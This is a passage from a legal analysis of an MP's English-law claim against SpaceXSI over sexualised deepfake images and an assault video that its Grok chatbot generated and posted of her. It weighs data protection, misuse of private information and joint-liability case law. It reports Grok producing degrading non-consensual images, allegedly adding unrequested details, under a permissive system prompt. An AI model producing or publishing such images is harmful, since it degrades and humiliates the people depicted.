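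SpaceXSI's best evidence against that description is its ban on pornographic likenesses, which shows that the company did not want such pictures, at least on paper. A court would probably give the ban less weight if Asato proves that SpaceXSI used the system prompt to tell Grok there were no restrictions on adult content, because the company would then have forbidden users to request something it had told Grok to allow.

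The company's control over the means is clearer. It decided that Grok would accept photographs of people other than the user, that a request needed no evidence of consent and that the result would appear in public. It still makes such decisions when it adjusts its filters, because they determine how the service treats people's pictures. In the statement about the American lawsuits that Silverman quoted, the company said "we keep testing and adjusting" its protections as abusers change tactics.

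Step 0 is of limited use to Asato because the system prompt contained no information about her, so writing it did not involve processing her data. It matters as evidence that the company determined the means of the later steps. Training did involve processing her data if the company used pictures of her. SpaceXSI could not blame a user for that processing, but Asato would need to prove that the company used the pictures.

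At steps 6 and 7, the company might argue that X was responsible instead. The ICO (2026) has opened formal investigations into X.AI LLC (SpaceXSI's name at the time) and X's Irish company over how they processed personal data in relation to Grok. Two companies can be joint controllers, and under Article 26 a person may enforce her rights against either. Evidence that X helped decide how her data was used would therefore not remove SpaceXSI from the case, unless it showed that SpaceXSI had no part in the decision.

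### What the regulator has said about generative AI

The ICO's published view of who controls a generative model mostly favours Asato. According to its 2024 consultation paper, a developer that runs its own model as a consumer chatbot is a controller for "a lot of the processing activities involved at this stage". In one example, the ICO describes a company that builds a consumer application on its own model as the sole decision-maker on the purposes and means of processing.

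Technology companies objected, according to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*. They accepted that they were controllers while developing a model, but argued that they had too little influence over its later use to be controllers then. The ICO kept its position, reasoning that a developer's early decisions, such as the choice of training data and safeguards, can largely determine how the model will process data later. It considered developers of closed models, which customers cannot inspect or change, unlikely to be merely processors.

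The disagreement was mostly about models that one business supplies to another. SpaceXSI's position is harder to defend because Grok is its own product. If the company says that X ran the version of Grok on X, its case becomes one where the ICO thinks joint control is likely.

The guidance has limits as evidence, though. The ICO presented the consultation paper as "emerging thinking" and received only 16 responses to it, and a court does not have to agree with a regulator. The paper also does not discuss an individual who types an abusive request, and it refers to "a lot of" the processing without specifying the rest. SpaceXSI can argue that the guidance does not cover producing one picture of one woman at a stranger's request.

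### The duties Asato says the company broke

If SpaceXSI was a controller, it had to comply with Article 5, which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing and accurate data. Article 5 also makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it complied, so the company cannot wait for Asato to explain how its closed software works.

Article 6 requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Asato did not consent, so the company would probably rely on legitimate interests, which covers necessary processing unless the person's interests outweigh the reasons for it. SpaceXSI can reasonably argue that it has a legitimate interest in running an image generator. It would be much harder to claim one in producing a video of an MP being assaulted, especially as the company says the video broke its terms. The company can cite those terms to argue that the purpose was the user's, but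 they undermine any argument that the processing was justified.

Article 9 prohibits the processing of specially protected data, including data about a person's sex life, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Asato's television interview was public, but the assault scene never happened, so she did not make it public. Woods considers that non-consensual intimate images clearly count as sensitive data, though the limits of the category are uncertain. The video is more likely to qualify than a picture that only puts her in a bikini, which may not reveal anything about her sex life. A court could therefore find that Article 9 covers only some of the images.

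The right to object in Article 21 applies when a company relies on legitimate interests. Once someone objects, the controller must stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Asato's post of 12 January made her refusal public, but SpaceXSI could say a post on X is not an objection addressed to the company. Her lawyers' later requests for removal are a safer basis for an objection, although they came too late to affect the first images.

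### Data protection by design

Article 25 fits Asato's complaint best. It requires a controller to build in safeguards both when deciding how a system will work and while operating it. Whether those safeguards are adequate depends on the available technology, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people, all of which concern the company's choices. Users do not design Grok, so blaming them does not answer a claim that its design was inadequate.

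The article also requires a controller to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". The Grok account posted its pictures publicly and automatically. The rule exists to protect the person whose data it is, and Asato did nothing to publish these images. That would be an answer to SpaceXSI if it argued that the user intervened by making the request.

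Asato would still have to prove that better safeguards were reasonably available in early January. The restrictions of 14 January are good evidence that they were. SpaceXSI can reply that a later improvement does not prove the earlier design was unlawful, but that reply is less convincing because the abuse had begun months earlier.

The claim under Article 25 still depends on showing that SpaceXSI was a controller. If a company makes products for others to use, the law's introductory text only encourages it to design them with data protection in mind. If the court accepted the comparison with photo-editing software, this part of the claim would fail along with the rest.

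Both sides can cite the ICO's report of 8 October 2026 on large AI developers. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the regulator chose 11 companies to supervise, partly because of their UK market share and the risk that they would break the rules. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, SpaceXSI, when it began its formal investigation of Grok, so the company's absence from the list of those making changes is not evidence that it refused to cooperate.

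SpaceXSI can argue that a court should not single it out if the whole industry has trouble complying with data protection law. It can quote the regulator, which acknowledged in the report that current training practices "present technical challenges" for following that law, including the principle of design (Privacy Laws & Business, *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that developers collect so much material that they may take in some sensitive data, yet none of the exceptions in Article 9 neatly fits the development of a model.

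That would help the company with the claim about training, but much less with the claim about the images. Removing one woman's data from a trained model may be very difficult, but refusing to undress her in a photograph is easier, and Asato says that other chatbots already refused. In its 2024 response, the ICO doubted that filtering a model's output is enough to protect people's rights, because the data remains inside the model. Even if the company could not yet remove her data, it would still have to explain why it had not blocked the images.

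### Compensation when more than one party is at fault

Under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, a person can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and under the Data Protection Act 2018 that damage includes distress. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The company therefore has to prove more than that the user was mostly to blame.

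The CJEU considered harm caused by an outsider in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which is persuasive but not binding in Britain. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax authority and published the data of millions of people. The Court held that the authority could not avoid paying compensation merely because criminals had done it. The authority had to prove that the damage did not result from its own failure to protect the data. SpaceXSI could rely on that defence if a user had defeated a well-designed filter, but it would be harder to do so for a plain request that Grok was built to accept.

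When several controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82 makes each of them liable to the claimant for all the damage. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares. Asato could therefore claim full compensation from SpaceXSI even if a court found the anonymous users more blameworthy, and the company would have to find those users to recover their shares. Its best response is that requesting the image and generating it were separate operations, so it should pay only for the damage its own operation caused. That might not reduce the compensation by much, since most of the distress presumably came from the finished images and their publication.

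### Private users and an American defendant

The UK GDPR does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household reasons. Users who had Grok post pictures of Asato on X probably cannot rely on this exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), which still binds the High Court, the CJEU held that a Swedish church volunteer who described her colleagues on a public website had gone beyond household activity, because anyone on the internet could read what she wrote.

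A user who made a picture in Grok's app and never shared it has a better claim to the household exemption, but the exemption does not cover the company. The law's introductory text says that the rules still apply to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. If the user were exempt and SpaceXSI were right that only the user was the controller, nobody would owe a controller's duties for that picture. The CJEU has read the definition of controller broadly to avoid such gaps.

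SpaceXSI is an American company, but Article 3 extends the UK GDPR to foreign businesses in two main situations. The first is when they process data in the context of the activities of an establishment in Britain. The second is when they have no establishment there but process the data of people in Britain in connection with offering them goods or services, or with monitoring their behaviour. Grok was available to British users, and Asato was a British user of X. The company could object that it processed these pictures to serve the people who requested them, who may have been abroad. Reuters did not report the company making this objection.

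## Misuse of private information: whether the company itself misused anything

Data protection law can make a company responsible for general decisions it made when designing a system. Asato's other ground, misuse of private information, is narrower because she must show that SpaceXSI itself did something wrong with her private information. English judges have repeatedly dismissed such claims against companies that only made it possible for someone else to do harm.

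### The two-stage test

The modern test comes from *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Daily Mirror had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was going to Narcotics Anonymous, and printed pictures that a photographer had taken from a parked car. Because she had publicly denied taking drugs, her lawyers accepted that the paper could correct the record, but they objected to it publishing the details of her treatment and the photographs. She won £3,500 in damages by three votes to two, but all five judges agreed on the principles.

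A court first decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did, it weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression, and neither right has automatic priority. The Supreme Court applied the same test in *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), ruling that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy about the investigation until they are charged. At the first stage, judges consider all the circumstances, including what the claimant was doing, whether she consented, how the intrusion affected her and its purpose. Asato did not consent, and her lawyers say the purpose was to degrade her.

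The reports of SpaceXSI's defence do not mention freedom of expression, but the company could raise it. Asato is a politician, and politicians have to put up with a good deal of mockery. However, an example from Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in *Campbell*, helps her case. If a politician appoints a lover to public office, he wrote, the press may have good reason to reveal the relationship, but adding intimate photographs would be "too intrusive and demeaning". His example involved real photographs and a real news story. An invented video of an assault, with no news story, would be much harder to justify. A picture of an MP in a bikini is closer to caricature, so the company could defend it more easily.

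Misuse of private information concerns what someone does with information, however careful they are. It developed from breach of confidence, an older rule against revealing secrets. Computer Weekly wrongly described it as "akin to negligence". Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care the law requires.

According to Deka Chambers' *The proper scope of the Tort of Misuse of Private Information* (2021), a claimant in negligence cannot recover for distress or anxiety that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. A claimant in misuse can recover for distress, which helps Asato. But carelessness, the core of a negligence claim, is not enough for misuse. That helps the company, because much of her complaint is about how carelessly it designed Grok.

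### The shop, the hackers and the open window

*Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) is the English decision that helps SpaceXSI most. DSG ran the Currys PC World shops. In 2017 and 2018, hackers broke into its systems and installed malicious software on 5,930 tills, according to 4 Pump Court's *Warren v DSG Retail Ltd [2021] EWHC 2168*, a note by a barristers' chambers. The hackers may have accessed the data of about 14 million people. One customer, Darren Warren, sued for up to £5,000, saying that the attack had compromised his name, contact details and date of birth.

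Mr Justice Saini threw out the misuse claim before trial, along with claims for breach of confidence and negligence, even though the Information Commissioner had already found DSG's security inadequate. Misuse can be unintentional, he said, but "it still requires a 'use': that is, a positive action". He compared DSG to a father who carelessly leaves a window open, allowing a burglar to steal the son's bank statements. In that case, only the burglar has misused the statements.

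Other claimants then tried to describe similar failures as actions in *Graeme Smith & Others v TalkTalk Telecom Group Plc* (2022), a High Court case before the same judge. TalkTalk, a telecoms company, had built an online portal and given staff at an outside contractor wide access to its customers' details. Dishonest employees used it to take data, and fraudsters then phoned customers pretending to be from TalkTalk. In a separate attack in 2015, hackers got in through web pages with a known flaw, for which a fix had existed since 2012. The claimants argued that building the portal and publishing the pages were positive acts.

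Saini J agreed that the distinction between acts and omissions was unhelpful, because a skilled lawyer can turn almost any omission into an act by going back a little further in time. He asked instead whether the company's own conduct amounted to misusing the information, and concluded that it did not. TalkTalk had created a weakness, but criminals had misused the information. He called the claim "a negligence action masquerading as a claim for MPI" (misuse of private information). He added that a company does not itself misuse information even if it knows that criminals are exploiting its system, though it might share liability with them if they had a common plan.

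5 Essex Chambers' *Smith* (2022), a barristers' bulletin on the ruling, called *Warren* "the much-quoted friend of Defendant lawyers". SpaceXSI might want to quote it too, because Asato's complaint is largely about how Grok was designed, and Saini J rejected a claim about what TalkTalk "did defectively in system design". If her lawyers prove only that the company wrote a permissive system prompt, loosened its filters and ignored warnings, that would be close to what the TalkTalk claimants alleged. Those facts fit more naturally into her data protection claim.

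The dispute over the DSG hack split in the same way. Warren's claim that DSG had broken its statutory duty to keep data secure survived, and Saini J sent it to a lower court. The regulator's case against the company was still going in February 2026, when the Court of Appeal ruled on the scope of that duty in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026). RPC's *ICO v DSG* explains that the court sided with the regulator and returned the case to a tribunal. A company can defeat a misuse claim and still face years of litigation over the same events under data protection law.

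### Why Grok is different from a hacked shop

DSG and TalkTalk held information that outsiders took and misused. Grok's users could get a picture of Asato by asking for one, without breaking into anything. On her account, the system did more or less what its makers had built it to do, adding details of its own. The father in Saini J's example would be in a different position if he had installed a machine that copied his son's bank statements for anyone who asked and displayed the copies on the front door.

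The TalkTalk claimants said that the company had "published" faulty web pages, and Saini J answered that it had published the pages, not the customers' information. By contrast, the Grok account posted the images themselves. Asato says the company admits controlling that account. If it does, SpaceXSI could hardly say that it only failed to prevent misuse by others.

The harm also had a different source. Saini J found that the TalkTalk customers lost money and suffered distress because of what the fraudsters did later. Most of Asato's distress presumably came from the images and their appearance on X, both of which Grok's software produced.

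SpaceXSI can still make a respectable argument from these cases. Saini J wanted courts to look at substance and practical reality, and in practical terms the anonymous user set out to humiliate Asato. A library does not misuse a private letter just because a visitor copies it on the library's photocopier. The company can argue that Grok is a more elaborate photocopier, operated by the user.

That comparison might work for a chatbot that privately gives its user exactly what he asked for. It works less well for a service that shows the result to the public, and it fails for any detail that no user requested. On Asato's account, the pulling up of her clothing in the video was such a detail. If the user did not ask for it and the company did not misuse anything by producing it, then nobody misused anything, which a judge may find hard to accept. SpaceXSI would reply that some harmful events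 involve no legal wrong by anyone, and that Asato must prove misuse by this defendant even if there is no one else to sue.

Knowledge is harder for her to establish. In *Campbell*, Lord Nicholls said the duty falls on a person who receives information that he "knows or ought to know" is private. Apparently nobody at SpaceXSI saw the images of Asato before Grok posted them. Her lawyers can rely on "ought to know", because by 11 January the company had already restricted image generation after widespread abuse. They can also rely on *Warren*, where Saini J accepted that a misuse may be unintentional. But neither judge was considering a machine that acts without any employee's involvement.

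SpaceXSI may also say that X ran the account, so its own part ended when Grok generated the picture. That would weaken Asato's case but not necessarily defeat it, because a company can misuse private information without publishing it. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld damages for people whose voicemails journalists had hacked, including for hacking that never led to a published story. But those journalists had listened to real messages, while Grok worked from a television interview that anyone could watch, so Asato would have to show that the invented picture was itself private information.

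### What the defamation cases add

English judges have considered automated publishing more often in defamation, the law that protects reputation. A defendant is liable in defamation only for publishing a statement, which means communicating it to someone other than the person it is about. SpaceXSI can draw on three decisions about internet companies that handled other people's words.

In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), a man sued several people over posts in online discussion groups, along with their internet providers. Mr Justice Eady dismissed the claims against the providers. He held that a publisher must be knowingly involved in publishing the particular words, and that merely carrying them is not enough. SpaceXSI could argue that it knew no more about the pictures of Asato than the providers knew about those posts.

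*Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009) is closer to what the company says about prompts. A training business complained that Google's search results displayed an extract from a web forum accusing the business of running a scam. Eady J held that Google had not published the extract, because its software had produced the result without human involvement, in response to search terms Google had not chosen. He also thought it significant that Google could not control what future users would type. If a judge treated prompts like search terms, the company's statement that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" would be a strong answer to the privacy claim.

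The third case, *Tamiz v Google* (2013), is less favourable to the company. A former council candidate sued over anonymous comments on a blog that Google hosted. The Court of Appeal held that Google was not a publisher before he complained, but thought it might arguably have become one afterwards by leaving up comments it could have removed, much as a club can become responsible for a notice it knowingly leaves on its board. The claim failed anyway because any damage in that period was trivial. SpaceXSI reviewed the images of Asato and decided to leave some online, so this reasoning could count against it for those images, even if its only involvement in making them was through its software.

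All three comparisons fail for the same reason. Other people had written the forum posts, the accusation of a scam and the blog comments, and the internet companies only carried, found or stored them. But no picture of Asato in a bikini existed until Grok made one. A closer comparison would be an artist who draws whatever passers-by suggest and displays the drawings in a shop window. The passers-by supply the ideas, but the artist makes and displays the drawings, so he does more than carry other people's messages as a telephone company does.

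SpaceXSI would answer that an artist knows what he is drawing, and that Eady J stressed the absence of human involvement at Google. Eady J did stress this, but he was dealing with software that copied a few lines from an existing page. He had no reason to decide whether a company also escapes responsibility when its software composes the offending material itself. His decision also concerned defamation, and a judge cannot assume that the same answer applies to misuse of private information, which has its own test. Google's search engine did not make it a publisher in defamation, yet five years later, in *Google Spain*, the same kind of service made it a controller under data protection law.

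### Whether an obvious fake can be private

SpaceXSI also argues, in answer to the privacy claim, that the images it left online are obvious fiction. If the court agrees, Asato's claim about those images fails at the first stage of the test, and the court does not have to decide whether the company or its users misused her information.

The leading case on false information favours Asato. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the folk singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend who had written a book about her. The friend argued that McKennitt could not claim privacy in passages she said were untrue. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a court must decide whether information is private, not whether it is true. Otherwise, a claimant would have to publicly confirm the accurate parts of a story to protect them.

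That reason for the rule applies less well to Grok's images. Asato loses nothing by saying that the assault in the video never happened, because nobody suggests it did. The book about McKennitt also came from someone who knew her, so readers had grounds to believe it. SpaceXSI argues that the images are not only false but too implausible to tell anyone anything about Asato. Under *McKennitt*, the company cannot win on falsity alone, but the judges in that case did not consider a fake that deceives nobody.

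The company's phrase about "reasonable and sensible persons" resembles the language of defamation law, in which an older case about fake sexual pictures had the outcome the company would want. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a Sunday newspaper printed pictures that put the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords held that the actors had no claim in defamation, because anyone who read the whole article would know that they had not posed.

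Defamation protects a person's reputation, so it matters a great deal whether readers believe what they see. Privacy law also protects what Lord Hoffmann in *Campbell* called "human autonomy and dignity", including "the right to the esteem and respect of other people". A degrading picture can damage a woman's dignity even when everyone knows it is fake. *Charleston* was also decided before the Human Rights Act 1998 led judges to develop misuse of private information in its present form, so the actors could not have relied on that claim.

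The cases on photographs partly support each side. In *Douglas v Hello!* (2005), about unauthorised pictures of the wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones, the Court of Appeal said that a photograph makes the viewer a spectator of what it shows, and sometimes a voyeur. A realistic sexual deepfake has much the same effect, whether or not the viewer believes it is real. But the wedding pictures, unlike a deepfake, showed something that had happened. In *Campbell*, Baroness Hale, in the majority, said that the activity in a photograph must itself be private, and that Campbell could not have complained about a picture of her going out for milk. English law gives people no general right to control their own image. SpaceXSI can argue that its software showed no private activity of Asato's, because the activity in the images never took place.

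In answer, Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, told Computer Weekly that the image looks exactly like the victim and that its point is to degrade her. The likeness is the more persuasive argument. A realistic picture appears to show what a particular woman looks like undressed, and most people would regard that as private whether or not the picture is accurate. The intention to degrade her is relevant because judges consider the purpose of an intrusion, but it cannot by itself make something private information, since a cruel cartoon may have the same purpose and reveal nothing.

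Viewers may also find a picture realistic even if they know an AI system made it. SpaceXSI conflates "AI-generated", "fictitious" and "implausible". The bikini pictures were certainly AI-generated and fictitious, but a judge will have to see them to decide whether they were implausible.

One of the company's two answers to the privacy claim also weakens the other. Viewers could tell that the images were artificial partly because they appeared under Grok's name, often below the request that had prompted them. But relying on that label draws attention to the fact that an account for SpaceXSI's own product published the images. An image also loses the label when someone saves it and posts it elsewhere, though SpaceXSI could fairly say that it is not responsible for every later copy.

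### Questions still open

No English court has decided whether a company uses information when its software generates a picture automatically, or whether a convincing sexual image that everyone knows to be fake is private information. Slaughter and May described privacy and data protection law as untested on the output of generative AI. The firm also suggested that a ruling against the developer on misuse could lead to the developer being held liable for other wrongs, such as defamation. That possibility may make a judge cautious about finding for Asato in broad terms.

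*Warren* and the TalkTalk case do not rule out a decision in Asato's favour. Both are High Court rulings, which the Court of Appeal can overrule, and Saini J made them before trial, when a judge considers whether a claim is too weak to continue. Another judge had let claimants suing Ticketmaster over a hack add a misuse claim, even though Ticketmaster had cited *Warren*. Nobody has reported SpaceXSI asking the court to dismiss Asato's privacy claim early. If it did, she could argue that a judge should first find out what the software did, particularly as the company holds so much of the evidence.

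The court could also find that SpaceXSI misused Asato's private information by producing the assault video but not by producing some of the pictures. Her claim is strongest for the video, because it depicts sexual violence and because she says Grok added details that no user requested. It is weakest for a plain bikini picture that closely followed a user's words, since the user supplied most of the idea and the picture reveals less.

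Asato could recover less if she won under data protection law but lost on misuse. *Gulati* allows damages for losing control of private information, separately from distress, but in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court refused compensation for loss of control alone under the previous data protection act. Claimants also often insure themselves against having to pay the other side's costs if they lose. 4 Pump Court notes that a successful claimant can recover the premium from the defendant in a privacy claim but not in a data protection claim. Whether Asato has such insurance is not public.

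## English cases on tools that other people misuse

SpaceXSI could accept that somebody misused Asato's private information but argue that the user did it. A court that agreed would then have to decide whether the company was also liable as a joint tortfeasor, meaning someone who shares liability for the same civil wrong. English courts rarely treat the supplier of a tool as a joint tortfeasor, largely because of a case about cassette recorders that the record industry lost in 1988.

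### The twin-deck tape recorder

In the 1980s the electronics company Amstrad made tape recorders with two cassette decks, and the shop chain Dixons sold them. Buyers could copy an album at high speed from a recorded cassette to a blank one. Copying music at home without permission infringed copyright, but it was very common. In *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1988), the House of Lords noted that an original recording cost £5 or £10 and a home copy less than £1, and that there were on average two infringing copies for every authorised one.

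People who copied records at home were almost impossible to detect, and suing one successfully would hardly deter the rest, so the record companies sued Amstrad and Dixons instead. They argued that it was unlawful to make a machine that the public would use to copy records, or at least to advertise it in a way that encouraged copying. According to a case summary of *MCA Records Inc and Another v Charly Records Ltd and others*, a later case that relied on *Amstrad*, the record companies wanted to stop Amstrad selling the machines without reasonable precautions to protect their copyrights.

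In 1985, during a dispute with the record industry, Amstrad asked the High Court to declare its machines lawful, and the judge refused. According to a summary of the ruling, *Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc v British Phonographic Industry Limited*, he held that Amstrad was authorising infringement and was a joint tortfeasor. Three years later, the House of Lords unanimously decided the opposite.

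Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech, rejected each argument for making Amstrad liable. Copyright law forbids authorising someone else to copy, but authorising means granting, or claiming to grant, the right to do it. Amstrad had only made copying possible. A person is also liable for procuring a wrong, which means inducing or persuading someone to commit it. Amstrad had not done this, because it had advertised to the public at large, and a buyer who copied unlawfully would do so "because he chooses to do so". Amstrad and its customers had not acted together under a common plan either, since each buyer decided alone what to use the machine for.

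Knowing that many buyers would probably break the law was not enough to make Amstrad liable. Lord Sumption later explained why in *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish Limited* (2015), a Supreme Court case about joint liability. A manufacturer has no control over a machine after selling it, so a claim against the manufacturer would have to rest on knowledge alone.

SpaceXSI's statement about users' prompts closely resembles Lord Templeman's reasoning about the buyers in *Amstrad*. Users chose to ask for pictures of Asato, just as Amstrad's customers chose to copy records. If Grok is a tool in the same sense as a tape recorder, *Amstrad* strongly supports the company's argument.

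### What makes a helper jointly liable

*Fish & Fish* arose from a 2010 conservation campaign in which activists from Sea Shepherd, an American organisation, allegedly rammed a fish farm's cage off Malta and released the bluefin tuna inside. The farm sued Sea Shepherd's British sister charity, which had passed on £1,730 in donations and found two volunteers, who delivered a pump to the ship and worked on it for a day.

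The judges agreed that a helper is jointly liable if it gave more than trivial assistance, if it did so under a common design with the main wrongdoer, and if the act they planned was a civil wrong. Help without a shared plan is not enough, even when the helper knows what the other person intends. The court decided by three votes to two that the British charity was not liable, because the majority thought the trial judge had been entitled to treat its contribution as trivial.

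In *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), the Supreme Court held that someone who procures or assists a wrong is liable only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful. They do not need to know the law, and deliberately turning a blind eye counts as knowledge. Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra ran a clothing business whose "Santa Monica Polo Club" logos infringed the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks. Their company was liable because trade mark infringement requires no knowledge or fault. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal had held the Ahmeds liable on the same strict basis, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

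SpaceXSI's contribution to the images of Asato was more than trivial, since Grok made them. What the company knew is less clear. Apparently no one there knew about these particular images beforehand. Lord Neuberger said in *Fish & Fish* that a helper need not know the victim's identity in advance, and that merely believing a wrong to be possible is not enough, but that a helper who realises it is practically inevitable, should the occasion arise, may be liable. By 9 January, two days before users began asking for pictures of Asato, the company had restricted image generation in response to widespread abuse. Further abuse of the same kind was then close to inevitable.

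SpaceXSI could reply that knowing about abuse in general differs from knowing the essential facts about a particular picture, including whether the woman in it had consented. Asato's lawyers would probably argue that telling Grok to "assume good intent" was a decision not to find out. The instruction alone probably doesn't show that, because a company might write it to stop its chatbot refusing harmless questions. It would be stronger evidence if the company kept it for image requests after learning how people were using the feature.

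Asato would find a common design hardest to prove. In *Lifestyle Equities*, Lord Leggatt said that people act together only if each has an intention that the other understands and shares. This requires some communication, though not necessarily in words, as in David Hume's example, which he borrowed, of two men rowing a boat in time. A user who asked Grok for a picture communicated with software, and no employee at SpaceXSI needed to know about the request.

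Asato could argue that the company had agreed in advance to fulfil such requests, because the courts accept that a common design can depend on something that may or may not happen. But the shared plan would have to be to produce abusive pictures, and the company can say that it planned only to produce pictures. Lord Neuberger said that a helper is not liable just because someone carried out a shared activity unlawfully, if they could perfectly well have done it lawfully. SpaceXSI probably has the stronger argument on this point.

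SpaceXSI's terms of use may also help its argument. Lord Neuberger thought there would be a "powerful case" for excusing a helper who had insisted that the other party commit no wrongs and honestly believed it would not. SpaceXSI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people looks like a condition of that kind. But by the second week of January, the company could hardly have believed that users were obeying the ban.

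Asato could also argue that the company procured the abuse, but this would be difficult under *Amstrad*, in which Lord Templeman said that procuring generally means persuading an individual to commit a particular wrong. American law is somewhat more favourable to claimants. In *Grokster* (2005), which Lord Sumption discussed, the US Supreme Court held file-sharing companies liable because they had promoted their software for copyright infringement. Promoting a chatbot as rebellious, or offering a "spicy" setting, is quite different from promoting it as a way to undress women without their consent.

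For these reasons, Asato's main case is that the company itself broke the law, and joint liability with the user is a fallback. Published accounts of her particulars do not mention joint liability. If she wants to rely on it, the Ahmeds' case shows why she should plead early what the company knew. The trade mark owners tried to add an allegation of knowledge after the first of two trials. The court refused, and they lost because they had not proved knowledge.

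### Newzbin and continuing control

A supplier that stays involved after its customers start using the tool is in a weaker position than Amstrad. Newzbin ran a website that indexed files on Usenet, an old internet discussion system. According to IPKat's *A fable for modern times* (2010), the film studios that sued Newzbin alleged that it found and categorised unlawful copies of films, let users search for them and gave users a one-click way to get them. SCL's *Copyright Infringement and Intermediaries* (2010) reported that the site made more than £1 million a year and that its premium members paid for access.

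In *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corpn v Newzbin Ltd* (2010), Mr Justice Kitchin held Newzbin liable for its members' infringements. The law firm CMS's note, *High court upholds claim of copyright infringement in internet discussion system*, explains that he took guidance from *Amstrad* and accepted that even knowing assistance is not enough for liability. But Newzbin had done much more than assist. He found that it had followed "a deliberate course of conduct", well aware that most of the material in its film section was commercial and that members who downloaded it were infringing copyright.

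Kitchin J considered how close the supplier was to its users, whether infringement was inevitable, how much control the supplier kept and whether it tried to prevent infringement. A High Court judge later applied his test to the sellers of a "mod menu", a program for altering a video game. The judge found that using the program would inevitably infringe copyright and that the sellers had a close relationship with their customers.

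Amstrad could not disable the second cassette deck once a customer had taken the machine home, whereas Newzbin could delete an entry from its index at any time. The January restrictions on Grok showed that SpaceXSI had similar control over its tool. SpaceXSI can also cite those restrictions as steps to prevent abuse, although the more effective one came after users had made the pictures of Asato.

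SpaceXSI's best answer is that Newzbin's film section existed to supply copies of commercial films, whereas people use Grok to make many kinds of picture for innocent reasons. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that most of Grok's posted images were sexualised only partly weakens that answer, because the group counted swimwear images as sexualised and did not know who had consented. A judge would need better evidence to describe Grok's image feature as mainly a means of abuse.

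The studios wanted an order keeping all infringing material out of Newzbin's index. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which monitors European media law, reported that Kitchin J would grant only a narrower order protecting the films whose copyright the studios owned.

### Getty Images and the watermarks

In November 2025 a High Court judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, rejected an argument much like SpaceXSI's in a trade mark case. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had sued Stability AI, the British developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of the pictures that users generated had a recognisable, often distorted copy of a Getty Images or iStock watermark. Stability argued that only its customers, not the company, had used those trade marks.

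To use a trade mark in the legal sense, a company must take some active part in the use and have direct or indirect control over it. Creating the technical conditions for somebody else to use the mark is not enough. The CJEU had applied this rule in favour of Google, which let advertisers pay to appear beside searches for brand names, eBay, whose sellers listed branded goods, and Amazon, which had stored perfume for another seller. Stability argued that it, too, had only supplied the means for others to use the marks.

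Stability's barrister suggested to Hany Farid, Getty's expert witness, that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control. Farid agreed up to a point, but said that users have no control over what the model learned from or what filters the company applies. He contrasted this with Photoshop, where the person painting a picture places every pixel. The barrister still said in his closing argument that the user was completely in control of the model. When the judge questioned this, he accepted that it was an overstatement.

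The evidence about Stability's own website supported Farid. Stability checked prompts before they reached the model and filtered the pictures it produced. It also scanned prompts for celebrities' names and changed them where necessary to prevent realistic fakes of well-known people. This matters for Asato because it shows a developer altering users' words before the model receives them, and suggests that restricting pictures of public figures was technically possible years before Grok's image feature appeared. However, a filter that recognises names would not necessarily recognise an unnamed woman in a photograph.

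Smith J rejected the argument that users were wholly responsible. Stability had more control over pictures made on its own website than over those made with downloaded copies of the model, but it was not a passive supplier in either case. It had released the model and was responsible for its training data. Terms of use that made customers responsible for their pictures did not change who had control in practice. SpaceXSI's policies contain a similar rule about outputs, and a judge could treat it the same way.

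The watermarks were especially awkward for Stability because nobody wanted them, and Stability itself said that they spoiled a picture. A user could not sensibly be said to control whether a watermark appeared when he had neither requested nor wanted one, while Stability could have removed watermarked photographs from the training data. Asato makes a similar point about unrequested details in the video of her. If she proves this, the comparison is good, except that a user who asked for a video of an assault may have welcomed the extra detail, and SpaceXSI could say that it followed from the kind of scene he requested.

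SpaceXSI can quote another part of the judgment in its favour. Stability had pointed out that Getty's own lawyers once told the Court of Appeal that users commit the crime when they prompt a model to make child abuse material. Stability added that users also choose the prompts for other pornography. Smith J said this was true but "not the full story". She said watermarks differed from pornography and violent images because they could appear when the user had not tried to generate them. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, a legal commentary, interprets the ruling as leaving room to hold users responsible for outputs they deliberately seek.

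That reading would cover a user who asked for a picture of Asato in a bikini and received exactly that. It would not by itself excuse the company, since a user and a developer can both be responsible. Smith J made the remark about pornography while considering the trade mark question of how an ordinary customer would understand the watermark. She was not deciding who must compensate the victim of an abusive image.

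#### The appeal, and the limits of the ruling

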